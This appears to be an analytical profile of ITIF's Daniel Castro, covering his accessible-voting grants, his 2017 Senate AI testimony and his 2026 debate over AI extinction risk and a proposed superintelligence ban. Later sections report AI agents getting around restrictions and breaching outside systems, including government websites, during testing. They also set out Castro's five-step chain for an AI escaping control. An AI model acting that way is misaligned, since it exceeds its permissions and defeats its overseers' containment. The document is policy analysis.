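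A few years after his paper on electronic voting, Castro took on a more practical role at ITIF, directing two research projects on voting for people with disabilities. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency that helps states run elections, funded both. According to ITIF (2010), the EAC awarded $500,000 in October 2010 for the Military Heroes Initiative, which studied voting by service members disabled in combat. In May 2011 it awarded ITIF and its partners $2.5 million for the larger project, the Accessible Voting Technology Initiative, according to ITIF (2011).

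The two grants totaled $3 million of the $8 million Congress had appropriated for accessible voting. The largest grant, $4.5 million, went to a coalition led by Clemson University, and the remaining $500,000 paid for technical help from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

ITIF worked with universities and designers on accessible voting. Castro's webinar slides, *Accessible Voting Technology Initiative* (2014), divided the larger project into three phases: defining the problem, designing a solution and looking to the future. The University of Washington examined how accessible existing voting systems were, the University of Utah studied barriers to political participation, and Georgia Tech researchers observed how people with disabilities vote. ITIF also ran a public design challenge with the firm IDEO. Another project, listed in the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Information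 Technology and Innovation Foundation* (2025), looked at voting in long-term care homes.

The EAC's Pat Leahy credited the programme with more than 50 research and development projects (Leahy, in *The Election Assistance Commission, National Institute of Standards and Technology*), but this total includes Clemson's work. ITIF's biography of Castro mentions prototypes, pilot projects and the first 3D-printed election hardware. The most tangible result in the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Accessible Voting Technology Initiative* is Prime III, an open-source voting system that officials tried out in several elections. It was the work of Juan Gilbert, who led the Clemson team. None of this shows how many people found it easier to vote.

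As project director, Castro administered a federal grant, and ITIF passed some of the money on to other research teams. This probably gave him more say over public resources than any of his advisory posts did. The role gave him no authority over elections, because state and local officials choose voting equipment.

ITIF also says that he gave the keynote speech at the 2016 White House Disability and Inclusive Technology Summit.

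Castro sits on three advisory bodies outside government, according to his ITIF biography. He is on the public policy advisory board of EMPOWER, a European-funded research programme on data governance. He also sits on the Future of XR Advisory Council, which deals with extended reality (which includes virtual and augmented reality), and on the Data Policy Advisory Council, which advises industry on data issues.

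## AI policy, from the 2017 Senate hearing to the ITIF presidency

On 12 December 2017, a year before Congress passed the open data law, Castro told a Senate subcommittee that the United States needed a national strategy for artificial intelligence. He was by then a vice president of ITIF. Canada, China, Japan and the United Kingdom had all announced plans, he said, while the American government had not even declared that it meant to lead. The printed record of the hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019), contains his five proposals for the government:

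- fund more of the AI research that companies are unlikely to pay for, and coordinate it across agencies
- train more AI specialists, support retraining, and let American firms recruit skilled computer scientists from abroad
- review federal and state rules for barriers to commercial AI in fields such as transport, health care and finance
- keep publishing datasets that developers can use, and help companies share data, for instance on the safety of self-driving cars
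- measure how far businesses have adopted AI, as it had done with rural electrification

Most of this would have the government do more, but Castro was much more sparing with regulation. He wanted separate rules for sectors such as lending and road transport instead of one law for all AI. He thought regulators should judge a system by its outcomes, not make its owner disclose how it works. He also wanted them to take enforcement action only against firms that cause tangible harm, and not over harmless mistakes.

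He based these rules on what he called the innovation principle, under which policymakers should address risks as they arise, or let the market do so, and not hold back progress because of speculative concerns. He contrasted it with the precautionary principle, which he defined as requiring proof that a new technology is safe before anyone may use it. That is a very strict version of the principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration states only that, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A policymaker could accept the Rio version and still let companies release AI systems that nobody has proved safe.

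### The right to explanation and the market for fairness

Castro's main example of what to avoid was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which was due to take effect in May 2018. He said it gave people the right to an explanation of automated decisions and to human review of them. A firm that wanted to automate lending from start to finish would need staff to hear appeals from rejected applicants, which would defeat the purpose of automating. He also disliked the GDPR's limits on reusing data for new purposes, because they would keep companies from applying AI to data they already held.

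Lending is an awkward example for Castro's objection to a right to an explanation. Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons on request, and online lending developed under that rule. The rule is sector-specific, which fits Castro's approach, but it is also a right to an explanation. His objection is stronger against a general right that covers every industry, including those where a wrong decision does the customer little harm.

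He expected companies to correct many problems, including bias, without intervention. "One company's hidden biases are another company's business opportunities," he wrote. If some lenders' algorithms kept refusing minority applicants with good credit, competitors would have a reason to seek out those applicants.

This requires the competitors to know which of the rejected applicants are good risks. If every lender trains its system on similar records with few loans to a particular group, they may all make the same mistake, and the people they turn down never get to show that they would have repaid. Castro also argued that discrimination law applies whether a person or a program makes the decision.

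### Schatz, Felten and the questions

Senator Brian Schatz, also a sponsor of the open data bill, wanted more than this and planned a bill to create an independent federal commission. The commission would advise and coordinate the 16 or more agencies dealing with AI and address hard ethical questions. An employer may not ask applicants about their religion, for example, but can buy software that infers it from social media. Schatz also said the government should not buy or use AI systems it cannot explain.

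He told Castro that he did not think the aim was to "race as fast as we can in all sectors". His main worry was policing. If a department trains a system on where it found crime in the past, the system sends officers back to the same places, where they find more crime, and those findings are added to the training data. Competition cannot fix this, because the people the police stop cannot choose another police department. Castro's market argument does not address this case, though he had claimed only that it would work "in many cases". He also offered to work with senators on their bills.

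Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, was closer to Castro on regulation. He saw no need for special AI rules and thought regulators should adapt existing ones. He also agreed that disclosure has limits, since code may contain trade secrets and even a system's designers may struggle to predict what it will do. But Felten called real-world examples of biased AI "well documented", and he wanted new structures to give agencies more expertise, which was one purpose of Schatz's commission. As an alternative to full disclosure, he suggested borrowing from safety engineering. A developer would state which safety or fairness properties a system has and under what conditions, then support those claims with evidence from design reviews, laboratory tests and monitoring. Developers would have to do more under this approach than under Castro's outcomes rule, because they would need much of the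 evidence before anyone is harmed.

EPIC, the privacy group that later opposed the SECURE Data Act, sent the committee a letter on the day of the hearing. The group had been campaigning for algorithmic transparency, the kind of general requirement that Castro wanted Congress to avoid.

Castro mostly held his position under questioning. Asked by Senator Ted Cruz about barriers to AI, he said that financial regulators should focus less on seeing the algorithm and more on whether its results were fair, and that the country needed "fewer cops and more sandboxes" (a sandbox is a scheme that lets firms test products under relaxed rules). He told Senator Tom Udall that AI could improve privacy, because people mind a clerk seeing their purchases more than a computer processing them. His argument holds for embarrassment, but less so for the harms he had warned about in 2010, when he argued against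 Do Not Track, because a bank's software can raise someone's interest rate without any human looking at the file.

Castro's arguments were weakest on jobs. A well-known Oxford study had estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. He dismissed it partly because it was "not peer reviewed", but a peer-reviewed journal had published it in January 2017. His better objection was that its list of vulnerable occupations included fashion models and barbers.

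Senators also sent written questions. In reply to Udall, Castro said AI could reduce hiring managers' implicit bias, and that people can fix a faulty system faster than they can change human habits. Senator Gary Peters asked whether businesses were planning for a shift from low-wage to highly skilled work. Castro disputed the premise, citing a government projection that restaurants and bars would add more jobs than any other industry by 2026. He used this to show which jobs were growing fastest, although the number of jobs added is a different measure from the rate of growth. He hoped automation would reduce the number of these low-wage jobs, and he proposed a tax credit for worker training because companies were spending less on it than they had 15 years earlier.

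Castro gave his most useful answer to Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked whether some tasks were too sensitive to hand over to algorithms. He wrote that AI, like people, should always have some oversight, and that the amount should depend on the risk to the individuals involved. He added that mistakes are a problem only if they go undetected. This is reasonable for a bad film recommendation, but detecting the mistake afterwards is not enough if a self-driving car hits someone. Matching oversight to risk handles that case much better and could justify quite strict rules if the risk were large.

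Nobody at the 2017 hearing thought human extinction from AI was a near-term risk. Castro said in his written testimony that computer systems able to fully mimic the human brain would exist only in Hollywood scripts for the foreseeable future. Felten and IBM's Dario Gil also told Cruz that such systems were far off, though Gil admitted that when scientists say "20-plus years" they mean they don't know.

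### Taking over ITIF

On 16 September 2025 ITIF announced that Atkinson would retire at the end of April 2026 and that its board had unanimously chosen Castro to succeed him. Castro took up the post on 4 May 2026 and now has a much wider remit, leading all of ITIF's analysts and fellows. According to ITIF, their subjects extend beyond data and AI to antitrust, trade, clean energy, broadband and the life sciences. He also speaks for the whole organisation when it takes a position on a bill.

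ITIF kept the same direction when Castro became president. Atkinson said Castro had already been shaping ITIF's strategy, operations and communications, and the other senior managers stayed. In his statement on taking office, Castro put AI first among the policy decisions he expected to shape economies for generations.

### The September essay

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that people building advanced AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (research on making AI systems do what people intend), agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind expressed support.

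Castro replied on 16 September in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. He accepted that AI makes fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation easier, and that AI agents had found ways around restrictions in controlled tests. But he saw no empirical basis for a figure such as 10 per cent, since there is no record of similar events from which to calculate one. He broke the extinction scenario into a chain of conditions:

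1. An AI system becomes vastly more capable.
2. It has or develops objectives that conflict with human interests.
3. It gains enough autonomy and resources to act on them.
4. Humans fail to detect or contain it.
5. It overcomes the remaining technical, institutional and physical obstacles.

He wrote that researchers had demonstrated parts of this chain but had little evidence that the whole sequence would occur in the real world. He compared the warnings with earlier fears that self-replicating nanomachines would consume the planet, or that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed it. He also argued that progress could make AI safer, because more capable systems would give researchers better tools for finding vulnerabilities, testing safeguards and studying how models work.

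Castro opposes slowing AI development itself, but he supports tests for dangerous capabilities, better containment and monitoring of models, stronger cybersecurity, and research on alignment. He also called for a national effort to use AI for cyber defence. His position differs from that of President Trump, who called AI safety warnings a "hoax" that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

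### The Sanders-Casar bill

The most sweeping proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules in place. People who tried to evade the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

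In a statement published by ITIF (2026), Castro called such a ban "a profound mistake". He argued that it would mean giving up medical, scientific and economic benefits because of mostly speculative risks, and that China would carry on regardless. He wanted safety research, testing and security work to proceed alongside the development of more capable systems, and asked Congress to keep strengthening that work.

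He could have said more about the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. Depending on how the agency read "broad range", the definition might include systems that most people would not call superintelligent.

His argument about China is incomplete, because the bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. In a November 2025 opinion article for China Daily, Castro had described AI safety as a shared goal for the two countries, like nuclear reactor safety or pandemic surveillance. These positions are compatible, since China might cooperate on preventing accidents while refusing to stop development. But if the two governments can agree on some safety measures, China might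 also accept limits under an agreement that it wouldn't adopt on its own.

The bill has support inside the industry it would restrict. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes endorsements from an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, but reports that the bill faces long odds in a Republican Congress.

### Common standards and two coalitions

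Most proposals fall between a ban and the existing voluntary system. Lau and colleagues report that on 29 September leading AI executives signed an accord on model safety with Trump, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Some companies also wanted an exemption from antitrust law so they could coordinate.

On 2 October Castro argued that common safety standards need not harm competition. That depends on what the companies agree to. Companies that all run the same test for dangerous capabilities can still compete on price, quality and speed, but if they agree on how fast to develop new models, they limit competition directly, whatever their motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects to leaving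 safety to the companies in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

On 16 November, in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, Castro described Congress as choosing between two bipartisan coalitions. The first joins progressives such as Sanders with populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon. Castro expected it to favour development pauses, moratoriums on data centres and expansive regulation, but he allowed that some of its proposals might address legitimate concerns. He preferred the second coalition, made up of pragmatists in both parties. It would spend more on AI safety research, make data centres pay their fair share of electricity costs, set environmental standards for them, and promote the use of AI in health care, education and transport. He wanted policy for workers to go beyond retraining and a stronger safety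 net and help them move faster into more productive jobs.

Amodei doesn't fit either group. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also published in November, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. But he opposes a general pause, and he runs one of the companies that Castro wants to see succeed. An account that puts pauses and broad safety rules mainly on the populist side leaves out the most serious rival to Castro's position.

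### What evidence should a restriction need?

Castro and his critics agree that catastrophe is possible and that research should continue. They disagree about how much evidence should be necessary before the government restricts development. A simple way to set out the problem is to say that a restriction is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of catastrophe without the restriction, *r* is the share of that risk the restriction removes, *L* is the loss if it happens and *C* is the cost of the restriction.

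Castro objects to the 10 per cent figure for *p*, and he is right that nobody can measure *p*. Hubinger's number is a personal judgement, and people who worry about AI are more likely to take jobs in alignment, so estimates from that field are not a neutral sample. Because *L* is enormous for human extinction, the formula could also justify restricting almost any technology on the basis of a tiny invented probability, so some minimum standard of evidence is necessary.

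But that standard cannot be a historical record of similar catastrophes, because none could exist before the first one. Deciding not to restrict AI also relies on an estimate of *p*, even if nobody writes it down. A long chain of conditions does not guarantee a low probability either. If each of Castro's five steps has a 20 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 1 in 3,000. If each has a 63 per cent chance, the result is about 10 per cent, roughly Hubinger's figure. The steps also depend on each other, since a vastly more capable system would be harder to contain.

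The collider is a poor comparison for Castro's purposes. Before switching it on, physicists published an analysis pointing out that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody has comparable evidence of safety for AI systems more capable than people. The nanomachine case is little evidence either way, because nobody has built the machines.

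Some evidence on the middle of the chain comes from Lau and colleagues, who report that in September AI companies disclosed new incidents in which agents breached outside systems during testing, including government websites. Castro had described the known problems as occurring in controlled settings, but these agents reached systems beyond the test. The incidents are very far from extinction and don't show that the agents had hostile goals, but they do show that containment sometimes fails at the companies that know these systems best. The Federal Trade Commission has since demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That is close to the enforcement Castro recommended in 2017, in which regulators act after something has gone wrong. This approach works for a hacked website,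 but nobody could use it after a catastrophe. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*.

The evidence needed should also depend on *C*. A permanent ban has a high *C*, and *r* may be small too if other countries carry on, so Castro's case against the Sanders-Casar bill is strong. His case against Amodei's plan is much weaker, because testing and risk assessments are cheap compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The drawback is that a wait of two or three months would use up part of the American lead over China, and repeated waits could use up more. But Castro's own point about better safety tools supports waiting, since researchers could use that time to test safeguards with the new model before it is used to help build a stronger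 one.

If evidence must come before restrictions, someone must be able to collect it and publish unwelcome results. Castro's preferred coalition would support the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Eight days before he published that article, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.
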